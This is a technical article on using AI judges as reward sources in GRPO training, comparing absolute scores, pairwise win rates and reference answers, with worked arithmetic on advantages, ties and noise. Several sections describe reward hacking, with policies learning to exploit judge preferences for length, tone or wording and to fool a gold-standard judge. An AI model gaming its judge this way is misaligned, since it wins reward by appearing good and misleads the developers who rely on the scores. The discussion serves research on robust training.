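# Absolute scores, pairwise comparisons and reference answers as rewards from AI judges

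## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and the score is its reward. For a language model, the output is a response to a prompt, and scoring it is usually the hard part. A program can check the final number in an arithmetic problem or run tests on code, but it cannot tell a good essay from a mediocre one, or sound advice from advice that only reads well. For such tasks, developers use a second model, the judge, and turn its verdicts into rewards.

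Judges come in two kinds, and with both, the policy receives a number as its reward. The first is a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on a large set of human choices between pairs of responses. The second is an ordinary language model that receives written instructions on how to assess a response and writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, argue for the second kind because, in their view, reward models that output only a number do no reasoning and are easy to game, while rule-based checkers need correct answers that are often hard to get. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompted judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on the standard tests.

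### One prompt, one training step

A training batch might include the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" The policy answers it several times, sampling words with some randomness so that the answers differ. These answers form a group, and each is a sibling of the others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), used groups of 64. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 8.

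The judge assesses the responses, and a formula turns its verdicts into one reward per response. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group, then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the words of the better responses more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. In the next step, the updated policy responds to new prompts. Liu and colleagues ran this process for up to 1,200 steps.

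Turning a verdict into a reward discards much of the judge's assessment. A judge may write that a response opened well and went wrong in its last sentence, but the training algorithm usually receives only one number, which it applies equally to every word of the response.

### Three formats for a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to ask a language model for a verdict. They were meant for evaluating chatbots, but developers have since used them for training too, and a recent handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), still organizes the subject around them. Suppose the policy has produced two responses to the Moon question. One explains that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth. The other makes the common mistake of claiming that the Moon does not turn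 at all.

In pointwise judging, the judge sees the question and one response, and returns an absolute score, say 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. A separate call scores the other response, perhaps as a 4. The judge never sees the two responses together, so it has only the instructions to help it apply the same standard to both.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees both responses at once and picks the better one or declares a tie. In some versions, it instead scores each response with both in view. Because it sees the two explanations together, the judge can notice that they contradict each other. But if the judge only picks a winner, its verdict doesn't show whether that response is good, since both could be poor.

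The third format adds a reference answer, which the judge uses as the standard of correctness or quality. Given a stored sentence saying that the Moon turns once per orbit, the judge can reject the second response without knowing any astronomy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this format for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. A reference can also help a lot when the judge is able to solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 with one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked directly but still accepted the faulty answer it was grading.

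The formats can overlap. A judge can use a reference answer while scoring one response or comparing two. Aggarwal and colleagues have the judge compare several responses at once instead of two.

### The stored answer as key and as opponent

In the literature, "reference answer" can mean either a correct answer that the response should match or a competing text that the response may improve on. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a model's technical report, uses both meanings. For tasks with a known correct answer, a judge rates on a five-grade scale how well the response agrees with it. For open-ended tasks, the judge compares the response with a stored "reference answer" and returns −1 if the response is worse, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the second meaning in a judge prompt,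 which introduces one of two texts as "a high-quality reference answer" and then has the judge decide which is better.

In the first use, the stored answer serves as an answer key. A response that agrees with the stored sentence about the Moon earns full reward, and adding more can't increase it. In the second use, the judge compares the response with the stored answer, so agreement earns roughly a tie. To do better, the response has to be clearer or fuller than the stored answer, or look that way to the judge. If the stored answer is wrong, the judge penalizes correct responses in the first use, whereas in the second the stored answer is just easier to beat.

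It is clearer to use "reference answer" only for the answer key, and "fixed baseline" for a stored response that the policy earns reward for beating. A fixed baseline stays the same while the policy improves. The alternative is to compare the policy's response with a sibling sample, which comes from the current policy and so improves with it.

### From verdict to advantage

One of the comparison methods in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) turns a pointwise verdict into a reward by simply dividing a score out of ten by ten. Liu and colleagues instead use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every digit it might write. They average the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the judge assigns 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 7, the expected score is 7.6, whereas the written digit alone would have been 8.

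For comparisons among siblings, both papers use the win rate, meaning the share of its comparisons that a response wins. In a group of G responses,

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of siblings that response } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}.$$

Scoring a group of eight responses takes eight calls to a pointwise judge, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. Using a fixed baseline requires only one comparison per response.

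GRPO does not use these rewards as they stand. It converts each into an advantage, the quantity that sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages a response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The subtraction in the numerator makes the reward relative to the group, so responses that score above the group's average get a positive advantage and become more likely, while those below it become less likely. Older methods estimated the expected reward with an additional model, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the group average as a substitute that takes less compute. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale, so a group with scores between 7.9 and 8.1 changes the policy about as much as one with scores between 2 and 9.

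Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step and uses only the difference from the mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. This extra weight looks like a bias, but it may help on the hardest prompts, where a single success in the group may be the most useful response for the policy to learn from.

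Four invented responses to the Moon question illustrate the arithmetic. In this example, the judge always prefers the response higher in the table.

| Response | Pointwise score | Advantage from score | Win rate against siblings | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.41 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 6 | −1.41 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

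The update discourages response D despite its respectable score, because the other responses in its group did better. B and C tie on the pointwise scale and so receive no push in either direction, while the comparisons separate them, rightly or wrongly. The win rates average one half, as they would in any group without ties, because every comparison produces exactly one win. The average reward therefore cannot rise during training, however much the policy improves. To see any progress, Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy with an outside model, GPT-4o. (They give the constant average as zero, which is true only after the mean is subtracted.)

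### Scores as win probabilities

Scores and comparisons are less separate than the table makes them look, because most reward models learn their scores from comparisons. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single underlying strength r and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between them:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

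Two responses of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the stronger response's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until the responses people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The finished model reads one response and outputs one number, so it works as a pointwise judge even though it was trained on pairs.

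The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes no probability, and a Bradley-Terry score of 3 means nothing without the scores of other responses. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. By contrast, a one-point difference on a prompted judge's 0-to-9 scale need not correspond to any particular chance of winning. Because the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single strength, it cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

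### Staying near the starting model

Training seldom begins from nothing. The policy starts as a competent language model, and unlimited pursuit of reward can ruin that competence. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

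where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the price of moving away. In practice the algorithm takes responses that the policy has just written and checks how much more probable they are under the policy than under the starting model. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes the logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The penalty is heaviest where the policy often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written, and a trick aimed at the judge may well be of that kind.

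*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and kept the KL penalty separate from the reward, so the advantages reflect only the judge's verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a KL penalty as part of most such training as of 2026, but Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it did not improve their results.

### Training reward and true quality

A judge's verdict is a proxy for quality, and the policy learns whatever raises the proxy. Early in training, reward and quality tend to rise together, but later the reward can keep rising while quality stalls or falls. This widening gap is the mark of reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) restates a formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Few judges of open-ended writing could avoid being hackable by this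 definition, because one such pair is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower concept, overoptimization, for the part of training in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases.

To see the gap one needs a measure of true quality, and human ratings at every stage of many training runs would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way round this that researchers still use. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and simply declared its scores to be the truth, calling it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. From those labels they trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d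 for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α governs the early gain and β, here unrelated to the price of the KL penalty, governs how soon the decline sets in. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

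Newer experiments replace the gold model with a strong language model, which serves as a gold-standard judge and is not used to compute the reward. Researchers can then measure the gap between the reward and the gold-standard judge's verdicts at every step. But those verdicts are still a model's opinion, and Liu and colleagues trained policies that learned to fool the gold-standard judge too.

### What to ask of each format

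Each format may give the policy something to exploit. A pointwise judge may consistently favor a confident tone. In a pairwise comparison, the policy can also gain by making the other response look worse. When the judge uses a reference answer, a response may earn the reward by only appearing to agree with it.

Rewards can also saturate at either end of the scale, so that nearly all responses receive the same one. *QUEST* (2026), on training agents to write research reports, describes a pointwise judge whose scores were close to the maximum in about half of all cases. After a switch to comparisons with a stronger model's reports, scored as win, tie or loss, the policy lost nearly every comparison because it was still much weaker, and the signal was again useless.

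Finally, rewards can vary widely across a batch without varying within any group. For example, a judge might give a 9 to every response on easy prompts and a 3 to every response on hard ones, which would make every advantage zero.

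## Theory: absolute scores on a short scale

A judge that scores responses from 1 to 10 can give only ten different scores, and a policy that already writes well may get just two or three of them. This is a problem for GRPO, which compares scores within each group of responses. A group whose scores are all equal provides no training signal. When the scores are nearly equal, a difference of one point, the smallest possible, can still produce a large update.

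### One point in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and the judge gives each a 9. Every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero instead of undefined. Eight scores of 2 would also give advantages of zero.

Now suppose the judge gives one of the eight responses an 8. The mean falls to 8.875 and the standard deviation becomes

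$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{7\,(0.125)^2+(0.875)^2}{8}}=\frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\approx 0.331.$$

Each of the seven 9s gets an advantage of 0.125/0.331, or about +0.38, and the 8 gets −0.875/0.331, or about −2.65. Without that one-point difference, there would be no update. The negative advantage on the one response equals the positive advantages on the other seven combined in magnitude.

The size of the drop does not affect the advantages. If the eighth response had scored 1 instead of 8, the mean would be 8, the standard deviation 2.65 and the advantages still +0.38 and −2.65. The policy therefore gets the same signal whether the judge found a minor flaw or a serious one.

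Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the whole update for rewards that are either right or wrong. If k of the G responses are correct, one prompt contributes

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where s̄₊ is the average change in parameters that would make the correct responses more probable, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones. GRPO ignores shifts and stretches of the scale, so the formula also covers a group that contains only 8s and 9s. The coefficient is 0.331 when the group splits seven to one and 0.5 when it splits evenly.

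*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also makes the earlier point that the division gives extra weight to prompts that are almost decided. This is true of the advantage of the odd response out, but the group as a whole still moves the policy less than an evenly split group does. The almost-decided group's coefficient is 66% of the even group's, and would be 44% without the division.

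### How often a whole group ties

Let q be the probability that a response to a given prompt gets the top score. The policy samples its responses independently, so the chance that all G of them get the top score is q multiplied by itself G times:

$$P(\text{all tie at the top})=q^{G}.$$

| Chance of top score, q | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
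| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Larger groups help until the judge is nearly saturated. At q = 0.99, even in a group of 64, all the scores tie more than half the time.

As the judge saturates, fewer groups contribute to training, and those that do depend increasingly on a single low score. Among groups whose scores are not all tied, 83% contain exactly one response below the top score at q = 0.95, and 97% do at q = 0.99.

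These figures assume that all prompts have the same q. If q varies, ties are more common than they would be if every prompt had the average q. For example, if half the prompts always get the top score and the other half get it 90% of the time, the average q is 0.95, but 72% of groups of eight tie.

Bay and Yearick calculated how often ties would occur on a real collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. They found that 44% of groups of eight answers would tie, with every answer right or every answer wrong. Sampling groups from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figure, 43%. A judge with ten grades should produce fewer ties than an automatic checker with two, but only if it uses the extra grades.

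### A judge that always gives the same score

Training often combines a judge's score with another reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove that a saturated judge then adds nothing. Their first lemma concerns a reward made of a constant c, shared by the whole group, and a part sᵢ that differs between responses. The constant raises the group's mean by c and leaves the standard deviation alone, so

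$$\frac{(c+s_i)-(c+\bar{s})}{\sigma}=\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma}.$$

A judge that adds the same score to every response therefore has no effect on the advantages. In their system, TraceLift, one model writes out its reasoning, and a second, fixed model uses that reasoning to produce the final answer. The judge scores the reasoning, and the reward is this score multiplied by the amount the reasoning raised the second model's success rate. A further lemma shows that if the judge's score is constant, the responses are still ranked by the second model's success rate.

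Han and colleagues also saw this in practice. When they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as the judge, it gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples. The resulting policy solved 51.5% of the coding problems, compared with 52.3% for a policy trained without a quality score. The small difference could come from the few lower scores or from ordinary variation between runs. Using a reward model trained to tell sound reasoning from deliberately damaged versions raised the figure to 54.9%, so there were differences in quality that a judge could have detected.

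### Noise at full size

The opposite failure occurs when scores do differ, but for no good reason. In any group that does not tie, the division guarantees that

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=1.$$

When the judge happens to give slightly different scores to eight equally good responses, the resulting advantages are therefore as large as those for eight responses that range from excellent to useless.

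Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out how often such noise pushes a response in the wrong direction. They treat each score as the true quality plus a random error, and define S as the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the errors. For a response whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group's mean,

$$P(\text{advantage has the correct sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

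where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, the probability is 86% if true differences and errors vary equally. It falls to 70% when the true variance is a quarter of the error variance, and approaches a coin flip as the true differences vanish. A policy that becomes more consistent during training will have smaller true differences within each group, while the judge's errors need not shrink at all. GRPO would then keep making updates of the same size with less and less information behind them.

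How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Random errors unrelated to the text should largely cancel over many steps, though they make training slower and less steady. Errors caused by the wording are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce wording the judge favours.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues found errors of the second kind. They took 60 travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes and made 55 versions of each, changing the presentation but not the content. With random sampling switched off, the judge Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical text, but its scores for different versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of up to about 1.3 points. Normalization would turn such a preference into full-sized advantages whenever the responses were otherwise similar. Researchers who train image generators have blamed this kind of amplification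 for reward hacking.

### Dropping the division

The simplest remedy is to drop the division, as in Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They attribute the extra weight on nearly decided prompts to normalizing advantages separately for each prompt, whereas researchers usually normalize them across a whole batch.

Without the division, the group of seven 9s and one 8 gets advantages of +0.125 and −0.875. If the 8 were a 1, the advantages would be +1 and −7. Small score differences therefore have little effect, which limits the damage from noise. The drawback is that prompts on which the judge's scores range from 2 to 9 dominate those on which it gives only 8s and 9s. Tied groups still contribute nothing.

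The evidence on whether to divide by σ is mixed and comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which tracked mathematics-style training with groups of eight, the average scaling factor 1/σ was only 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones, excluding tied groups. The overall distortion was therefore milder than the extreme cases suggest. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a direct test on an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the division improved its measure of how faithfully the model expresses uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

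Bay and Yearick's simulation favours keeping the division. They represented each of 6,000 prompts only by a probability of success and trained those probabilities directly. The quarter of prompts that began as the hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But the rewards in this simulation contain no errors, so a single success among eight responses is real and deserves the extra weight, whereas a saturated judge's one differing score may be a mistake.

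### Discarding tied groups

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. During training, the share of prompts that the policy always answered correctly kept growing, so each batch contained fewer useful groups. The system therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. Adding this step on top of several other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

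Later results are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling held back further improvement after about step 75 and required considerably more computation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it improved the hardest prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding ties concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty, and proposes drawing more responses for hard prompts instead.

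Discarding also changes the average advantage of the responses that remain. A top-scoring response is in a tied group only if all its siblings also get the top score, which has probability q^(G−1). For a lower-scoring response on a two-grade scale, the corresponding probability is (1−q)^(G−1). Removing the zeros from these groups multiplies the two average advantages by

$$\frac{1}{1-q^{G-1}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1-(1-q)^{G-1}}.$$

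On a hard prompt with q = 0.05 and eight responses, the factors are about 1 for successes and 3.3 for failures. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues from this asymmetry that the policy learns more to avoid the failures it has seen than to repeat its rare successes. On a saturated prompt with q = 0.95, the factors swap places. In both cases the advantages within each group still sum to zero, so the asymmetry affects the average response of each kind but not the balance of the update as a whole. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias from keeping only mixed groups but does not remove it.

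Discarding ties causes a more basic problem when a judge scores near the top of its scale. At q = 0.99, it takes on average 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses and as many judge calls, to find one whose scores are not all equal. Almost every group that is kept contains a single lower score. When a program checks the answers, that lower score marks a real error, but when a judge scores them, it may be the judge's mistake. If the responses are in fact equally good, discarding ties keeps exactly the groups in which the judge made a mistake.

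### Longer scales, repeated judgments and separate criteria

Another approach is to use a longer scale, which can greatly reduce ties. If a judge gives the top grade 95% of the time, and a new scale splits that grade into two that the judge uses equally, the chance that all eight responses tie falls from 66% to about 0.5%. But if the judge simply gives 90 out of 100 as often as it used to give 9 out of 10, ties remain just as likely. Extra grades help only to the extent that the judge can make finer distinctions, and normalization magnifies whatever distinctions the judge makes.

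Averaging several judgments of the same response can break ties and reduce noise. If the judgments are independent, averaging m of them divides the error variance by m. Four judgments would raise S from a quarter to one, and the chance of a correct sign in a group of eight from 70% to 86%. The gain disappears if each judgment repeats the same error. In the experiment by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, asking Gemini-3-Flash again about identical text would have yielded the same score each time. Averaging its scores over several rewordings of the response might help, though producing them would take more computation.

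A third option is to ask the judge separate yes-or-no questions and add up the answers. If a response meets each of ten independent criteria with probability 0.95, all eight responses in a group get full marks less than 2% of the time. In practice criteria overlap, so such ties will be more common.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) splits the score into separate criteria. The judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, such as advising emergency care for chest pain, and a formula combines the results into a graded reward. Accuracy on 500 unseen heart-related questions rose from 0.362 before training to 0.502 after it. This comparison measures the effect of all the training, so it does not show how much of the gain came from splitting the score.

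Adding up scores for separate criteria has its own weakness. Li and colleagues analyse a case with one hard criterion and one easy one, where meeting either earns the same credit. A policy can then earn the easy credit reliably and the hard credit only sometimes. They prove that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training converges to this behaviour, which favours the easy criterion, whatever the policy did at first, unless the behaviour meets both criteria every time. Normalizing each criterion's score separately before adding does not prevent this.

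They observed the same result with a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for both correctness and brevity on mathematics problems. The model solved 22% of problems within four attempts when the two rewards were simply added, and 58% when brevity earned credit only if the answer was correct. A judge's checklist could cause the same problem if it gives presentation as much credit as substance.

### Expected scores

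The expected score, the probability-weighted average described earlier, gives finer distinctions without another judge call. Take two responses that both receive a written 9. For the first, the judge gives 90% probability to a 9 and 10% to an 8, so its expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.9. For the second, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, which gives 8.6. Writing only the most probable digit hides that the judge is less certain about the second response. The expected score is also the value that the average of many independent draws from the same probabilities would approach, so using it removes the noise from sampling a single score. Han and colleagues use the same calculation in their trained reward model, with five grades for each aspect of the reasoning.

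Exact ties become very unlikely, since the judge would have to assign two responses almost identical probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine whether expected scores agree better with human opinion, but GRPO can still turn a small difference in expected score into a large difference in advantage. If seven responses have an expected score of 8.9 and one has 8.6, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, the same as for seven 9s and one 8. The advantages would be the same even if the last response had 8.89.

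The same happens when the scores are spread more evenly. A group with expected scores of 8.93, 8.92, 8.91, 8.90, 8.90, 8.89, 8.88 and 8.87 has advantages that run from +1.60 to −1.60. A group with scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 gets the same advantages, although its scores are a hundred times as far apart.

The first group would have tied on written digits and produced no update, but with expected scores it produces a full one. When the small differences in expected score track real flaws, the policy gains information that rounding had discarded. But they may instead track length or tone, and then training steadily pushes the policy towards whatever the judge slightly prefers, even on prompts where the written digits would have tied.

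The natural safeguard is to combine expected scores with Dr. GRPO. The advantages in the 8.9 and 8.6 example then shrink to about +0.04 and −0.26, so the update reflects the small size of the gap. A larger constant in GRPO's denominator would be a compromise. With a constant of half a point, the same responses would get advantages of +0.06 and −0.44, while advantages in groups with widely spread scores would change much less.

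### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Keeping small differences small also slows learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens even when the judge ranks every response correctly. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so a judge that gives 9.00 to good responses and 8.99 to worse ones can have a perfect record. Reward variance, by contrast, measures how far apart the rewards are for the responses the policy is likely to write.

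Their main theorem concerns ordinary policy-gradient training, without GRPO's division. The time T needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$T\;\ge\;C\cdot\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

where C depends on the model and the size of the desired improvement. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. When likely responses get nearly equal rewards, a small change to the policy barely alters its expected reward, so training has almost no slope to follow. Razin and colleagues prove that the slope also changes slowly in this region, which rules out a quick escape to steeper ground.

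One test of the theory used a strong reward model as the measure of true quality and trained policies with several substitutes for it. One substitute ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between scores, giving a variance of 0.11. Five others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate substitute than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward worked better than the true reward. However, high variance speeds up learning even where the judge rewards the wrong thing, and with longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could decline in true quality through reward hacking.

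Multiplying every reward by a constant would increase the variance, but Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies noise in the estimated update. In their preliminary experiments, it did not change the results. GRPO's division has a similar effect, with the largest multiplier in the groups whose scores vary least. This can restore the size of the advantages when scores are close together, but it adds no information to the judge's scores.

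Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model that separates the responses of one policy may give those of another nearly equal rewards. In their experiments with publicly available reward models, the most effective one differed between language models. The best reward model can also change during a training run, as the policy changes. A judge whose scores range from 3 to 8 at the start may later give almost every response a 9, even if it still applies its instructions correctly.

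## Theory: win rates against siblings and against a fixed baseline

Absolute scores on a short scale can crowd together at the top. Comparing sibling responses with each other prevents this because the judge must pick a winner, so the rewards always stay spread out, even when the responses are equally good. Comparing each response with a stored one prevents it only until the policy wins nearly every time, when the rewards bunch together again.

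### Evenly spaced rewards

Suppose the judge compares every pair in a group of G responses, never declares a tie, and is consistent, meaning that all its verdicts fit a single ranking. The best response beats all G−1 siblings, the next beats G−2, and the worst beats none. The win rates are therefore evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\frac{G+1}{12\,(G-1)}.$$

For a group of eight, the variance is about 0.107 and the standard deviation is 0.327, so the eight advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. No advantage can exceed √3 (about 1.73) in magnitude, whatever the group size. By contrast, a single low score among seven equal high ones gets an advantage of −2.65, and a larger group would make it more extreme.

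### Ranks without distances

Eight responses that range from excellent to useless get the same win rates against each other as eight that barely differ. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), which studies comparison-based training mostly on simulated control tasks, proves that the advantages stay the same under any change to the quality scale that preserves the order of the responses. In standard GRPO, they stay the same only if the scale is shifted or stretched. Yu's result also applies when a program computes the win rates from absolute scores, as *Pref-GRPO* (2025) does for generated images.

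In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that win counts reflect how far apart two responses are, because a much better response defeats more competitors. But this is true only if some competitors fall between the two. Yu shows that, averaged over many groups, a response's win rate is its chance of beating a fresh response from the current policy. The difference between two responses' win rates therefore measures the share of the policy's output that falls between them. If that share is 30%, the win rates differ by about 0.3, however large or small the quality gap is. Win rates reveal more about the quality gap when the judge's verdicts are partly random, because such a judge would split its votes on close pairs but not on clear ones.

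Discarding the distances between ratings can keep outliers from skewing the advantages. *HumorGen* (2026), on training models to write jokes, initially kept the gaps between the jokes' chess-style Elo ratings because ranks don't show how strongly the judge prefers one joke to another. However, a few very high ratings pulled up the mean, leaving the median advantage at −0.48. Replacing the ratings with ranks spaced evenly between −1 and 1 moved the median to zero.

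Yu also gives an example in which ignoring distances leads to the wrong choice. One action always earns 0. Another earns 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90% of comparisons, so training on win rates favours it. For a language model, the equivalent might be answering confidently from memory, which usually reads slightly better but is occasionally badly wrong. Absolute scores can fail in the same way. In Yu's simulations, GRPO with its usual division also chose the worse action in all 20 runs, and only undivided scores led to the better one.

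### Forced choices between equals

If all eight responses are equally good, a pointwise judge could give each a 9, and the policy would not change. A pairwise judge that must name a winner will still produce differences. If it always picks the longer response, the longest gets an advantage of +1.53 and the shortest −1.53, the same values as if the ranking reflected quality.

If the judge instead tosses a coin for each pair, its verdicts no longer fit a single ranking and the win rates bunch closer to one half. Their expected variance is

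$$\frac{1}{4\,(G-1)},$$

which for eight responses is one third of the variance under a consistent ranking. GRPO's division then scales these random differences back up to full size. With an even number of responses and no ties allowed, the win rates can never all be equal, because each of the eight would need 3.5 wins. Every group therefore produces an update.

This also makes two of the remedies for noisy absolute scores largely ineffective. Dynamic sampling discards only groups whose rewards are all equal, and there are none here. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), on training models that control robots, uses the same effect in a control experiment, where adding a random number to the reward gives attempts with the same outcome different rewards, so the filter usually keeps groups that it would otherwise have removed. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, does not help either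 when the ranking is consistent. The standard deviation is then 0.327 in every group of eight, so dividing by it only multiplies every advantage by about 3, much like a higher learning rate. When the judge's verdicts are coin tosses, dropping the division helps a little, reducing the typical update to about 58% of its size under a consistent ranking.

Allowing ties works better. If each side of a tie gets half a win, eight equal responses all have a win rate of one half and there is no update. If seven equal responses beat one worse one, their advantages are +0.38 and the worse response's is −2.65, the same as if the judge had given absolute scores of 9 to seven responses and 8 to the other. Without ties, the judge would have to rank the seven equal responses, and the one it ranked last among them would get −1.09, not far from the −1.53 of the response that is actually worse.

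The harm that forced choices do over a whole training run depends on how the judge makes them. Yu proves that errors do not change the direction of the average update if their probability depends only on how close the two outcomes are. A bias towards the response the judge reads first also leaves that direction unchanged if the order is unrelated to the content. Both kinds of error make the update noisier. Yu tested this on a simulated spacecraft landing, where training with correct comparisons reached a score of 262. Reversing about a quarter of the verdicts lowered the score to 258 when the errors fell on near ties, to 250 when they came from presentation order, and to 70 when they fell on clear and close comparisons alike.

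A preference for longer text does not meet Yu's condition. It may decide only close comparisons, but it decides them all in favor of the longer text, so the policy can learn to exploit it, as it can with absolute scores.

### An average reward that cannot rise

Sibling win rates always average one half, so the training curve stays flat whether the policy improves, stays the same or gets worse. The policy can still learn. Yu shows that the expected update raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, and the next step replaces that copy with a newer one. In the simple case where each possible response has a fixed quality, Yu proves that the expected update is zero only when all the responses the policy gives are equally good. If they are equally good but not the best possible, moving a little probability to a better response causes later updates to move more probability the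 same way.

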